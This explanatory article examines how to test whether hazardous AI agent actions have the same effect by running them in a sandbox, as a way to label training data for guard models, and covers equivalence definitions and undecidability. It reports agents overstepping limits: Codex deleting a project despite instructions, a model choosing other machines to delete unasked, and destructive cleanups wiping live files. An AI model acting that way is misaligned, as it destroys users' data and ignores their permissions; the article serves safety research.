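# Checking whether hazardous agent actions are equivalent by running them in a sandbox and comparing the resulting state

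## What is being checked, and why wording is not enough

An AI agent can do the same damage with many different commands, and commands that look almost alike can have quite different effects. This is a problem for anyone who trains or tests a safety system for agents, because the training examples are labeled lines of text. One remedy is to run two actions from the same starting state in an isolated copy of a computer and compare what each changed. If the changes match, we have some reason to treat the actions alike, even if their wording is different.

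Researchers also use this idea outside safety. In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) graded language models that turn English requests into shell commands. Many utilities are interchangeable, so one request has several correct answers, and comparing the text of a model's command with a reference command would reject good ones. Instead, they ran both commands in identical environments and compared the results.

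### How an agent acts

*AutoSpec* (2026) defines an agent as a language model, a set of tools, and a loop that picks and invokes tools based on what the model writes. The model only produces text. A program called the harness reads that text, carries out the request on a computer, and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request.

Many of these requests are shell commands, which are lines a person would type into a terminal. `ls` lists the contents of a directory, `rm notes.txt` deletes a file, and `rm -r notes` deletes a directory and everything in it, normally without moving anything to a recycle bin. Others are tool calls, which are structured requests with a name and some arguments, such as `delete_directory(path="notes")`. The harness translates these into working code. Here, an *action* is a shell command, a tool call, or a short sequence of them that an agent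 issues.

Most actions do no harm, but the harmful ones can be very short. The user reports collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) include uses of `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. In one report, OpenAI's coding agent Codex deleted an entire project directory four times in a single session, although the user had told it not to delete anything.

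### Safety labels and the shortage of examples

A *safety label* is the mark, such as safe or unsafe, that developers attach to an action for training or testing a model. In an example from *AutoSpec*, a session is unsafe if the agent deletes the directory with the user's login keys, and safe if it only reads files. Developers use such labels to train guard models, which watch an agent and flag or block what it does. A similar signal can be used to train the agent itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a set-up in which a simulated user made conflicting edits while the model was working, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them, regardless of which commands it had used.

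Serious cases are hard to collect because they are rare. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) replayed 54,218 past internal coding tasks and had an automated monitor grade what the model did. The monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. Severity 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It includes deleting cloud data without approval, but also switching off monitoring systems and uploading private data to unapproved services, so destructive deletions must be rarer than these totals.

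At Astra's rate, a developer would have to go through about 1.6 million tasks to find a thousand such examples. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it rests on one company's traffic and one monitor. The shortage gets worse as models improve. In a separate set of workplace tasks that OpenAI designed to provoke mistakes, the rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.0% for Astra, before either model had seen any instructions about when to ask for confirmation. The rare cases are also spread unevenly across the kinds of harm. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which presents a family of guard models from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, warns that a few frequent patterns would dominate training if developers used the raw data unchanged.

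Developers therefore use language models to generate more examples. They start with a *seed action*, a hazardous example whose label they already know, and have a model write *variants*, which are rewordings or reimplementations meant to have the same effect. *ProjGuard* (2026) expands 50 base tasks into 980 variants, though some go beyond the original task. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 different language models as generators. Both works vary the instructions and other text that reach an agent more than the commands it produces, but they generate examples for the same reason, which is that it takes much less effort than finding them.

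Judging every variant from scratch would cancel much of that saving, so a variant usually inherits its seed's label. Some pipelines fix the label even earlier. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, a planning stage decides whether a run will be safe or unsafe before the run exists. A later stage writes the whole exchange, including invented tool output. A rule checker examines the format, and a model checks whether the behaviour fits the label, but both work only on the text. If the writing stage is wrong about what a command does, the invented output will contain the same mistake. The text will still be coherent, so a checker that only reads it may find nothing wrong.

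### How an inherited label goes wrong

Suppose `drafts` holds the only copies of somebody's chapters, and the seed action `rm -r drafts` is labeled unsafe. A generator might return `echo rm -r drafts` as a variant. It contains the whole seed command, but `echo` only prints the words after it, so the chapters are not deleted. The variant still carries the label "unsafe" even though it no longer does the harm.

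One such example does little damage, but many in a training set teach a guard model to react to the letters `rm -r`, so it raises alarms over manuals and log files that mention the command. In a test set, the error distorts the score because a guard that correctly allows the `echo` line is marked as missing a hazard. *SingGuard-NSFA* tries to prevent false alarms by pairing each risky example with a harmless one that has similar wording. This is sensible, but it depends on both examples being labeled correctly.

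The opposite error is to give an action a different label because it is worded differently, even though it does the same harm. Suppose the folder is managed with Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files, but nobody has yet told Git to track `drafts`. The command `git clean -xfd` removes everything that Git does not track, so it deletes the chapters just as `rm -r drafts` would. But it contains no `rm`, and "clean" sounds like housekeeping, so a hurried labeller, human or model, could well mark it safe. The OpenAI card on GPT-5.3-Codex lists this command among the dangerous operations that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can mask. A training set containing both commands would then label the same loss unsafe in one case and safe in the other, and a model could learn only the difference in wording from the pair.

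Tool names are no more reliable. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark that runs coding agents in a container and records what they change, includes a task where an agent could plausibly choose either a tool for relocating files or one for reclaiming space. The relocation tool moves files within the permitted area and adds a line to a log, while the reclaiming tool deletes a cache directory that others share. The difference is clear from the list of changed files.

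Some labelling rules are already based on consequences. *DreamGuard* (2026) marks the earliest action whose execution would cause a concrete hazard, and excludes actions that merely look unsafe or involve something sensitive. Where the source data has no reliable labels, a model proposes which action to mark and two human annotators review its choice, using the record of the run and what followed the action. This works well for runs that have taken place, but a newly generated variant has no such record, so the annotator has to predict what it would do.

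Careful reading is not always enough to make that prediction, because the text of a command may not contain the necessary information. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Some developers had complained of losing entire production databases, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. Willison (2026) quotes an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. Most commonly, the agent was running with full access and no sandbox, and the model tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, to point to a temporary directory. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake. A line that deletes `$HOME` reads the same in either case, but its effect depends on the variable's value when the line runs.

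TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports another case in which the damage depended on what a folder contained. A developer had asked a coding agent to rebuild a test copy of a project without touching the originals. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. The cleanup followed them and removed about 55,550 files, of which 48,218 belonged to the live project. The account comes from a single Reddit post, since deleted, but the mechanism is not unusual. If the folder had held ordinary copies, the same cleanup would have removed only those copies.

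Whether an action is hazardous also depends on what the user has permitted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking and ran its destructive cleanup on them. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a set of 211 original test scenarios and 650 generated variations, deliberately includes pairs of scenarios that test this kind of dependence. The agent's steps are identical within each pair, but a minimal change to the user's request or the environment flips the scenario's label.

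### The check in outline

The comparison takes place in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where an action can run without touching real systems. Many coding agents already work in one. According to the OpenAI card, the cloud version of Codex gives the agent a container that amounts to its own computer, with network access off by default. *SABER* also cuts its task containers off from the network. A sandbox limits the damage from an everyday agent's mistakes. It also helps with the comparison because everything inside is expendable, so a destructive action can run to the end and leave its full trace.

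The *starting state* is everything an action can depend on when it begins: the files, the settings, the user's permissions, the running processes, the clock, and the services the machine can reach. It includes the value of `$HOME` and the 614 junctions. A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a state that the tester can restore exactly, so that both actions run from the same starting state.

An *effect* is what an action changes or sends out when it runs from a given starting state. The starting state must be specified because the same command can have different effects on different machines. For example, `rm -r drafts` might delete a book manuscript on one machine but produce an error message on another that has no `drafts` directory.

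With these terms the procedure is short:

1. Restore the snapshot, so that the sandbox is in the chosen starting state.
2. Run one action, either the seed or the variant.
3. Record what the action changed and what it sent out, then go back to the first step for the other action.
4. Compare the two records.
5. Decide whether the effects are the same, and then whether the variant should keep the seed's label.

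The last step contains two decisions. The first is whether two effects match, which depends on files, processes and network traffic, and a program can do most of the checking. The second is whether an effect should be labelled "unsafe", which is a judgement about harm and permission that somebody has already made for the seed. The comparison tests whether that judgement can reasonably be applied to the variant too.

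### A running example

A small synthetic folder is enough to try this out. It contains a report and a directory with the only copies of three other files:

```
project/
    report.txt
    backups/
        january.csv
        february.csv
        march.csv
```

An agent working in `project` issues the seed action `rm -r backups`. The three files are gone, no other copy exists, and the user had not asked for their removal. The label is unsafe. A generator then produces five variants:

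1. `find backups -delete`. The `find` utility walks through a directory, and with this option it deletes whatever it comes to, the directory itself included.
2. `python3 -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('backups')"`. This starts the programming language Python and calls a function that removes a directory tree.
3. `mv backups /tmp/old`. The directory moves to `/tmp`, a place for temporary files, under a new name.
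4. `rm -r backup`. The generator has dropped the last letter of the name.
5. `rm -r "$TARGET"`. The shell replaces `$TARGET` with whatever that variable holds at the time, and `rm` deletes what it finds there.

The fourth variant is the closest to the seed in wording, differing by one character. The second shares little with the seed except the directory name, and the fifth doesn't share even that. If every variant is given the seed's label, all five enter the training set as unsafe, even if some of them are safe.

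## What it means for two actions to have the same effect

Two of the five variants of `rm -r backups` are hard to judge. `mv backups /tmp/old` moves the files without deleting them, and the effect of `rm -r "$TARGET"` depends on what the variable holds. A definition of "same effect" should cover these as well as the easy cases.

Clements, Kaashoek and colleagues (2015), in *The Scalable Commutativity Rule*, model an operating system as a function that takes a state and a request and returns a new state and a response. Westenfelder and colleagues similarly treat a shell command as something that turns an environment into output and a changed system. Here too, an action *a* is a function that takes a starting state *s* and returns an outcome *a(s)*. The outcome consists of the final state and everything that happened along the way, such as text printed, files read and messages sent.

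No tester records all of that. Let *O* be the observation set, and write *O(a(s))* for the part of the outcome that the comparison records. Let *S* be the range of starting states that matter. Then actions *a* and *b* are functionally equivalent, relative to *S* and *O*, when

*O(a(s)) = O(b(s)) for every s in S.*

Both runs begin from the same *s*, so their final states match if and only if their lists of changes match. A tester can compare either.

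A function gives exactly one outcome for each starting state. This is a simplification, because programs can draw random numbers and concurrent processes can finish in a different order each time. Clements and colleagues note that relations, which allow several outcomes for one input, could replace the functions in their model but would complicate the arguments. For simple file commands, assuming a single outcome is accurate enough, as long as *s* includes things like the clock.

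### How the two choices change the verdict

The range of starting states matters because two different commands can have the same effect in a particular folder. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in its account of a contest for translating English into shell commands. If a folder contains only `.txt` files, a command that deletes everything in it and a command that deletes only the `.txt` files both leave it empty.

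The same thing happens in the `project` folder with `rm backups/*` and `rm backups/*.csv`. All three files in `backups` are `.csv` files, so the two commands have the same effect. If *S* also includes a state in which `backups` contains `notes.txt`, their effects differ. Agarwal and colleagues point to earlier work on database queries that reduced such errors by testing in several environments.

A badly chosen range of states can make almost any two actions equivalent. Suppose *S* contains only states with no directory called `backups` or `backup`. Then `rm -r backups` and `rm -r backup` both fail and change nothing, so they are equivalent apart from the name in the error message. Any other command that does nothing in these states would also match. The range therefore has to include states in which the seed action does its damage.

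Whether two actions have the same effect depends just as much on the observation set, which is the part of the state the tester records. If the tester records only the contents of `project`, then `mv backups /tmp/old` matches the seed, because both remove the directory from `project`. If the tester also records `/tmp`, the two differ.

Adding starting states to *S*, or items to *O*, can turn a verdict of "same" into "different" but never the reverse. A match therefore means more when *S* is broad and *O* is detailed. But if *O* is detailed enough, even two runs of the same command will differ in their timestamps and process numbers.

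### A ladder from strict to loose

Most disagreements about whether two actions are "really" the same come from using different observation sets. Four common choices, from the strictest to the loosest, look like this for the seed action `rm -r backups`:

| What has to match | An action that matches the seed | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| The system calls | `rm -r "backups"` | Only the quotation marks, which the shell strips before `rm` starts |
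| The final state | `python3 -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('backups')"` | Python opens its own library files before it deletes anything |
| The hazard-relevant part of the final state | `rm -rv backups > removed.txt` | A new file lists what the command deleted |
| The class of harm | `truncate -s 0 backups/*.csv` | The three files still exist, but they are empty |

System calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system (for example, to open or delete a file), are too fine a measure for most purposes. Bailey, Oberheide and colleagues (2007), in *Automated Classification and Analysis of Internet Malware*, ran malicious programs in a virtual machine. They rejected individual system calls as too low-level to describe what each program did, and defined behaviour as "non-transient state changes" instead. Their profiles list the processes a program started, the files and Windows registry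 keys it modified, and the network connections it attempted. This is close to the second row of the table, except that a connection attempt is an event and may leave nothing in the final state.

Bailey and colleagues looked for a better description because antivirus products labeled programs inconsistently. In a collection from 2004, when McAfee's scanner gave two programs the same label, F-Prot's also did so only 13% of the time.

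Two actions that match on one row will usually match on the rows below it, but there are exceptions. A program can change a file that it has mapped into memory without making a system call for each change, so identical calls don't guarantee identical files. More importantly, two actions can leave the same final state and still do different harm, because some harms, such as disclosing a secret, don't change the disk.

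For safety labels, the third row is usually the most useful. Under the stricter standards, a stray log file is enough to cause a false mismatch. Under "class of harm", deleting one scratch file and deleting a year of accounts could both count as data loss. The third row's drawback is that somebody has to decide which parts of the state are relevant to the hazard, preferably before seeing the results.

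### At least as much harm

A developer doesn't always need two actions to be equivalent. For example, `rm -r backups report.txt` deletes the report as well as the directory, so it doesn't have the same effect as the seed. But if the seed is unsafe because it destroys the three files, this action is unsafe for the same reason.

Let *h(a(s))* be the set of harms in the outcome *a(s)*, such as the files the user has permanently lost. Action *b* does at least the harm of *a* when *h(a(s))* is contained in *h(b(s))* for every *s* in *S*. Unlike equivalence, this relation can hold in only one direction. The longer command does at least the harm of the seed, but not vice versa. Some pairs are not comparable. For example, deleting `january.csv` and deleting `march.csv` each cause a loss that the other does not.

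Morris (1968), in *Lambda-Calculus Models of Programming Languages*, builds equivalence from a one-sided relation. One expression extends another if it can replace the other in any larger expression without changing any answer the larger expression already gave. The larger expression may also give answers where it gave none before. Two expressions are equivalent when each extends the other. The relation for harm works the same way, except that when it holds in both directions, only the harms have to be the same. For example, `rm -rv backups > removed.txt` does the same harm as the seed, although it also creates a file.

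### Why "similar enough" is risky

Equality is transitive, so if *a* matches *b* and *b* matches *c* on the same *S* and *O*, then *a* matches *c*. The one-sided relation is transitive too. But many practical comparisons use a score and a cut-off, and these are not transitive.

Suppose a tester accepts two actions as similar if the sets of files they delete differ by at most one file. Take these three:

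- `rm backups/*.csv` deletes three files.
- `rm backups/january.csv backups/february.csv` deletes two.
- `rm backups/january.csv` deletes one.

Each action is similar to the next, but the first and last are not similar to each other because they differ by two files. By the same rule, the last action is similar to `ls backups`, which deletes nothing. If a generator starts with the action that deletes three files, makes variants of variants, and gives each one its parent's label, it can label a directory listing "unsafe" after three steps, even though every comparison passed.

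This also happens with real measurements. Bailey and colleagues give a table of distances between the behaviour profiles of ten malicious programs, where values near 0 mean nearly identical and values near 1 mean very different. The distance is 0.45 between programs C and E, 0.38 between E and G, and 0.64 between C and G. With a cut-off of 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, C is similar to E and E is similar to G, but C is not similar to G. McAfee's scanner assigned each of the three to a different family.

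The simplest protection is to compare every variant with the original seed, however many generations lie between them, so that differences cannot add up along the chain. This is still necessary with exact matching if the tests use different starting states. If *a* matches *b* on one range of starting states and *b* matches *c* on another, then *a* is only guaranteed to match *c* on the states that both ranges share, and there may be none.

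### Moving, reading and reordering

After `mv backups /tmp/old`, `backups` is missing from `project`, just as it would be after a deletion. But one more command can bring everything back, so the loss that made the seed unsafe has not happened yet. It may still happen, because many Linux systems empty `/tmp` at a restart or after some days. A comparison made immediately would give "different", while one made after a restart could give "same". The observation set therefore needs to specify a time as well as a list of places.

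Commands that read data are a problem for any comparison based on final states. Suppose `backups/january.csv` contains salaries invented for the test. `cat backups/january.csv` prints them, while `ls backups` prints only the file names. Neither command changes the contents of a file, so a comparison of files would show no difference between them. But the first command puts the salaries in the text that the harness returns to the model, which often runs on another company's servers.

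Recording which files each action opens helps, but the tester also has to record the output to tell some actions apart. For example, `wc -l backups/january.csv` opens the same file as `cat backups/january.csv` but prints only the number of lines and the file's name.

An agent can delete `january.csv` and `february.csv` in either order with the same effect. But running `cp -r backups saved` and then `rm -r backups` leaves a copy of the backups, while running the same commands in the opposite order leaves nothing. Clements and colleagues, who studied which operations can run at the same time without coordination, say that the order of some operations does not matter if it cannot be detected from their responses or through any possible future action.

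Whether the order of two actions matters can depend on the starting state. In one example, two processes each try to create a file called `a`, but only if it does not already exist. If `a` is absent at the start, the first process succeeds and the second gets an error, so the order affects the responses. If `a` already exists, both get the same error and the order makes no difference. The order also makes no difference when creating two files with different names in the same directory, provided that no links are involved.

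### Equal files that behave differently later

The exception for links points to a more general difficulty. The command `cp report.txt copy.txt` makes a second file with the same contents, while `ln report.txt copy.txt` gives the existing file a second name, called a hard link. A record of file names and contents is identical after both commands, even though their effects differ.

Suppose somebody then runs `echo draft > report.txt`, which replaces the report with one word. The old text survives in `copy.txt` if that file was made with `cp`, but is lost under both names if it was made with `ln`, so only `cp` gave the user a backup. This difference existed before the command ran, but it was hidden state, outside the observation set.

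Programming-language theorists deal with this through *contextual equivalence*. Pitts (2002), in *Operational Semantics and Program Equivalence*, informally defines two pieces of code as equivalent if replacing one with the other in any complete program leaves the observable results unchanged. This definition too depends on a choice of what to observe. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) describes the two as indistinguishable "from the point of view of the admitted observation". Mason and Talcott, in *Equivalence in functional languages with effects*, trace the idea from Morris's thesis through Plotkin's 1975 work to languages whose programs can change memory.

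Pitts gives an example of two functions that look the same until a program uses them in a way that reveals the difference. Each function takes a memory cell as input and returns one of its own two private cells. Function *f* returns its second cell if it receives its first, and function *g* returns its second cell if it receives its second. Otherwise, both return their first cell. The interpreter displays both functions as `<fun>`.

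To distinguish them, Pitts passes each function an unrelated cell, passes the result back to the same function, and checks whether the two results are equal. *f* returns the first cell and then the second, so the check gives "false". *g* returns the first cell both times, so the check gives "true".

The definition for agent actions can include later behaviour in the same way. Write *a; c* for action *a* followed by a further action *c*. Then *a* and *b* are contextually equivalent, for a set *C* of follow-up actions, when

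*O((a; c)(s)) = O((b; c)(s)) for every s in S and every c in C.*

If *C* includes the option of doing nothing, this definition also covers the earlier one. A single follow-up that separates two actions shows that they differ, but showing that they are equivalent requires considering every possible follow-up, which no general method can do for arbitrary programs.

Pitts also points out that the choice of observation hardly matters when all follow-ups are allowed. Observing whether the program finishes is enough, because a follow-up can examine any difference and then either stop or run forever. A tester with a sandbox has time for only a few follow-ups, so they have to record the state in detail after each run. In the `cp` and `ln` example, recording how many names each file has would be enough to tell the two commands apart.

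A more detailed record can also cause false mismatches. In another of Pitts's examples, one function keeps a running total, and a second keeps the negative of that total and reverses the sign before returning an answer. The stored numbers differ whenever the total is not zero, but any program that uses the functions behaves the same with either one. Similarly, if two databases store the same rows in a different order on disk, comparing the raw files would show a difference that may never affect anyone.

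### Changes that an action later undoes

An agent may delete a directory and then restore it from a copy. If the restored files are identical to the originals, the two steps have no *net* effect on them. The *transient* effect is that the files were missing for a while. Whether the transient effect should count depends on what the comparison is for.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) counts only the net effect of an agent's actions when comparing runs. One of its methods for estimating how likely an agent is to have completed a task is to run the task several times and see whether the results agree. A language model reads two transcripts of customer-service work and decides whether they reach the same outcome. Under its instructions, a write that the agent later reverses or amends "counts only by its end result". Extra harmless reads, retries and a different order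 of calls do not make two runs different.

One good reason for this rule is that agents correct their own mistakes. If an agent books a flight for Tuesday and then moves it to Wednesday, the customer has the same booking as if the agent had chosen Wednesday immediately. Programs also create and delete temporary files all the time, and counting each of these would produce many false mismatches.

The rule also worked reasonably well for its purpose. On simulated retail, airline and telecom tasks, the model judged 95% of pairs equivalent when both runs had succeeded, 22% when only one had, and 40% when both had failed. The last figure makes sense because there are many ways to fail. But the benchmarks determined success from the completed run, by checking its final state, its answers or whether it contained certain required actions. The results therefore provide little evidence about harm that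 occurred during a run but was gone by the end.

For some hazards, the harm that matters occurs before the system reaches its final state. If an agent makes a private folder public for ten minutes and then restores the permissions, anyone may have copied the contents in the meantime. If it deletes a running service and builds an identical one, customers have no service until the new one is ready.

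A disputed case at Amazon shows how this might look in practice. Citing the Financial Times, The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages involving AI* reports that in December 2025 engineers let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon disputes this account and blames misconfigured access controls, not AI. It says the interruption was brief and affected one service, a cost-tracking tool, in one of its 39 regions. Whichever version is right, the harm in a case like this is the interruption, and comparing the state before the deletion with the state after the rebuild could miss it completely.

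One response is to require that the two actions match at every intermediate point. In an example from Clements and colleagues, the order of two writes to the same value affects anyone who reads it immediately afterwards, but a third write then hides the difference. They therefore strengthened their definition so that the order must not matter at any stage. Such a requirement would usually be too strict for agent actions. `rm -r backups` and `find backups -delete` might remove the files in different orders and would then fail the test for no good reason.

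It is more practical to decide whether two actions have the same effect separately for each hazard. For lost files, the tester compares which files are missing at the end. For an interrupted service, the tester compares how long it was down, and for exposed data, whether the folder was open at any moment. The last two comparisons require a record of events during the run, so a tester who saves only a snapshot at the end cannot make them.

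### Equivalence relative to a task

Sometimes two commands are equivalent only because of what somebody asked for. Westenfelder and colleagues give the request "Print the disk usage of the current directory", which both `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` answer correctly. Both measure the current directory and everything in it. The first prints a plain number of blocks, usually of 1,024 bytes each on Linux (the paper calls them bytes). The second prints a rounded figure with a unit, such as `1.2M`. The outputs differ, but a person who wants to know how much space the directory takes up can use either.

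In their notation, an ideal comparison takes the task as an input along with the two outcomes, because the correct verdict depends on the task. If the task had been to produce a number that a script can add to other numbers, `1.2M` could make the script fail, and the commands would not be equivalent. Agarwal and colleagues give the similar example of `tree`, `ls -R` and `find`, which all list the files in a folder and its subfolders but arrange them differently.

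Because simple text comparison fails on such pairs, Westenfelder and colleagues have a language model compare the printed output in light of the request. This solves the formatting problem, but the verdict can vary between runs, as they acknowledge. The verdicts also may not be transitive. They might depend on which output comes first. Bouchard and Chauhan try to prevent this by telling their model that the order of the two transcripts carries no information.

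A comparison used for safety labels should include effects that don't matter to the task. If a user asks an agent to empty the `backups` folder, both `rm backups/*` and `mv backups/* /tmp` do so, and a comparison based only on the task could reasonably treat them as the same. A comparison for safety labels has to record that `rm` deleted the files and `mv` moved them to `/tmp`, even though the user only asked for an empty folder.

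## Why program equivalence cannot be decided in general

No program can read any two actions and always determine correctly whether they have the same effect. If one could, a developer could give it the seed and the variant and would not need to run either in a sandbox. The proof relies on an older result that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever finish.

### The halting problem

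A program *halts* on an input if it eventually finishes. It is often easy to tell whether a program halts. For example, `ls` does, and a loop with no exit does not. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts.

Suppose somebody had written a program *H* that takes the text of any program *P* and any input *x*, always finishes, and correctly returns either "halts" or "runs forever". Then anyone could use it to write another program, *D*, with these steps:

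1. Take the text of a program *P*.
2. Use *H* to find out whether *P* halts when its input is its own text.
3. If *H* returns "halts", loop forever. If *H* returns "runs forever", stop.

Suppose *D* is run on its own text. If *H* returns "halts" for this case, *D* loops forever, so *H* is wrong. If *H* returns "runs forever", *D* halts, so *H* is also wrong. *H* fails on this case whatever it does, so a correct *H* cannot exist.

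### From halting to equivalence

Take any program *P* and any input *x*. *P* should only compute, so if it would write files or send messages, run it in a simulator that keeps those changes in memory and throws them away. Then write two actions:

- *Q* runs *P* on *x* and then deletes `report.txt`.
- *R* only deletes `report.txt`.

If *P* halts on *x*, *Q* reaches the deletion, and both actions leave the folder without the report. If *P* runs forever, *Q* never reaches the deletion and the report remains. So *Q* and *R* have the same effect exactly when *P* halts on *x*.

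Suppose that a program *E* could decide whether any two actions are equivalent. To find out whether *P* halts on *x*, we would write *Q* and *R* and give them to *E*. We can write *Q* without running *P*. If *E* returns "same", *P* halts on *x*, and if it returns "different", *P* runs forever. We could therefore use *E* to build *H*, which is impossible, so *E* cannot exist either.

To compare two file deletions, *E* may have to solve a hard mathematical problem. Suppose *P* tries all positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and all exponents *n* above 2, and stops if it finds *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ*. This takes about a dozen lines of code. *P* never stops, so *Q* never deletes the report, but to establish this *E* would have to settle Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

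The argument uses a single starting state and records only whether one file exists. Restricting the starting states further or comparing less of the resulting state therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

But the result concerns a method that works for all pairs, and many individual pairs are easy to decide. Anyone who knows the shell can see that `rm -r backups` and `rm -r "backups"` do the same thing. The proof rules out a tool that accepts every pair, always finishes and is never wrong, so any real tool must lack at least one of these properties.

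### Harmful effects and Rice's theorem

Deciding only whether a variant deletes the report is no easier than deciding full equivalence. *Q* deletes the report exactly when *P* halts on *x*, so a program that could always tell whether a variant deletes the report would also solve the halting problem.

Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. If a property depends only on what a program does when it runs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it. "Deletes `report.txt`" is such a property, because `rm report.txt` has it and `ls` does not. "Sends a file to another machine" is another, and so is "does at least the harm of the seed", as long as the seed does some harm.

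Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, restate Rice's theorem in terms of how strictly programs are compared. A property divides programs into those that have it and those that lack it, so it is itself a very coarse notion of equivalence. Under the restated theorem, every notion of equivalence coarser than "computes the same function" is undecidable, except the one that treats all programs as equivalent. Loosening a comparison from "same final state" to "same class of harm" therefore does not make it decidable.

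By contrast, a program can always check simple properties of a command's text, such as whether it contains the letters `rm`. But relying on this kind of property gave `echo rm -r drafts` its wrong label.

### What a search can still establish

For some questions, only one of the two answers can always be confirmed. Suppose the tester cares about only one starting state, and the seed is known to finish from it. If the variant also finishes, comparing the two outcomes shows whether they are equivalent from that state. If the variant is still running after an hour, the tester can't tell whether it will ever finish.

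When there is no limit to the number of starting states, a finite number of runs can prove that two actions differ but not that they are equivalent, even if every run finishes. The tester can go through the states one by one and run both actions from each. If the actions differ anywhere, the search will eventually reach a state where they do, but if they never differ, it will go on forever. Computer scientists call a question *semi-decidable* when a search can confirm one of its two answers in this way.

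A small example shows that a better search method would not solve the problem. Choose *P* and *x* as before, and write a program *F* that takes a number *n*, runs *P* on *x* for *n* steps, and prints 1 if *P* has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. Let *G* always print 0. Both *F* and *G* halt on every input, and they agree on every input exactly when *P* never halts on *x*. Even if they agree for every *n* up to a million, *P* might still halt at step 1,000,001.

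Program equivalence is undecidable even when the programs are fast. *Complexity of equivalence relations and preorders from computability theory* (2013) shows that deciding whether two functions computable in quadratic time are equal is complete for a class called Π⁰₁. Quadratic time means that the running time grows no faster than the square of the input's length. Π⁰₁ contains the questions of the form "does this check succeed for every *n*?", where each single check always finishes. "Complete" means that the question belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

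A proof can sometimes show that two programs are equivalent when runs cannot, because it can cover infinitely many states at once. But no fixed set of proof rules can prove every true equivalence between programs that always halt. If one could, a computer could decide whether two such programs are equivalent by searching at the same time for a proof that they are and for a starting state from which their results differ. One of the searches would always succeed.

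Equivalence is even harder to decide when the programs may run forever. If two runs that never finish count as having the same outcome, then two actions are equivalent when, for every starting state from which either one finishes, there is some number of steps after which the other has also finished with the same recorded outcome. Questions of this form, "for every … there is some …", make up the class Π⁰₂. The number of steps has no upper limit, so while one action has finished and the other is still running, the tester has found neither a match nor a difference.

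Equivalence is as hard as any problem in this class. If *Q* is changed to read *x* from a file in the starting state, *Q* and *R* are equivalent exactly when *P* halts on every input. Deciding whether it does is Π⁰₂-complete, according to *Program Synthesis is Σ⁰₃-Complete* (2024). The paper also places ordinary safety verification, showing that a program finishes and stays safe on all inputs, at this level. No search can reliably confirm either answer to a question this hard. Even with a perfect halting checker, we would be back in the earlier situation, where a search finds every difference but never confirms sameness.

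Practical definitions of equivalence often leave out programs that hang. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) counts two programs as equivalent if the same initial state leads to equivalent final states, assuming both terminate normally. That assumption is reasonable for comparing two versions of a function, but a safety label also needs to cover the case where *Q* hangs, because the report is then still there.

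### Finite machines and time limits

These proofs assume unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. A computer with *N* possible states, cut off from outside input, either halts within *N* steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever. So halting is decidable for a real machine, and so is equivalence, because the number of starting states is also finite.

Decidability in principle is of little use here because *N* is too large for anyone to enumerate the states. A memory of just 100 bytes has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 241 digits. For a one-gigabyte disk, the number of states has about 2.4 billion digits.

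A time limit removes the problem of endless runs in a different way. In 60 seconds an action can read only a limited part of the state, which leaves a finite (though still enormous) number of cases to distinguish. But the test then compares only the effects produced within 60 seconds. If *P* needs an hour, *Q* has deleted nothing when time runs out. Its record then differs from that of *R*, although both would eventually have had the same effect, and it matches the record of an action that never deletes anything. The tester should therefore record a timeout as "no verdict" rather than as evidence for or against equivalence.

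### Languages in which equivalence can be proved

Another way to avoid undecidability is to restrict what the actions can do. *Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015) does this for Puppet, a language administrators use to describe how a machine should be set up. A Puppet file, or manifest, lists items such as packages, user accounts and configuration files. Puppet can set these up in any order unless the manifest states which depends on which. A forgotten dependency can therefore make the same manifest succeed on one machine and fail on another. To find such mistakes, the Rehearsal tool checks whether all permitted orders have the same effect.

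The tool first translates each item into a small language called FS, which can create directories and files, copy files, and remove files and empty directories. It can also test what is at a given path and choose between two steps. FS has no loops, so every program finishes. Each program also uses a finite set of paths and file contents, so the number of cases is finite.

Rehearsal turns two programs into a logical formula rather than going through these cases one at a time. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a starting file system from which the results differ. Any such file system is a concrete counterexample. If the solver establishes that none exists, the programs are equivalent from every starting file system. Shambaugh and colleagues proved that, within their model, the method reports two programs as equivalent if and only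 if they are.

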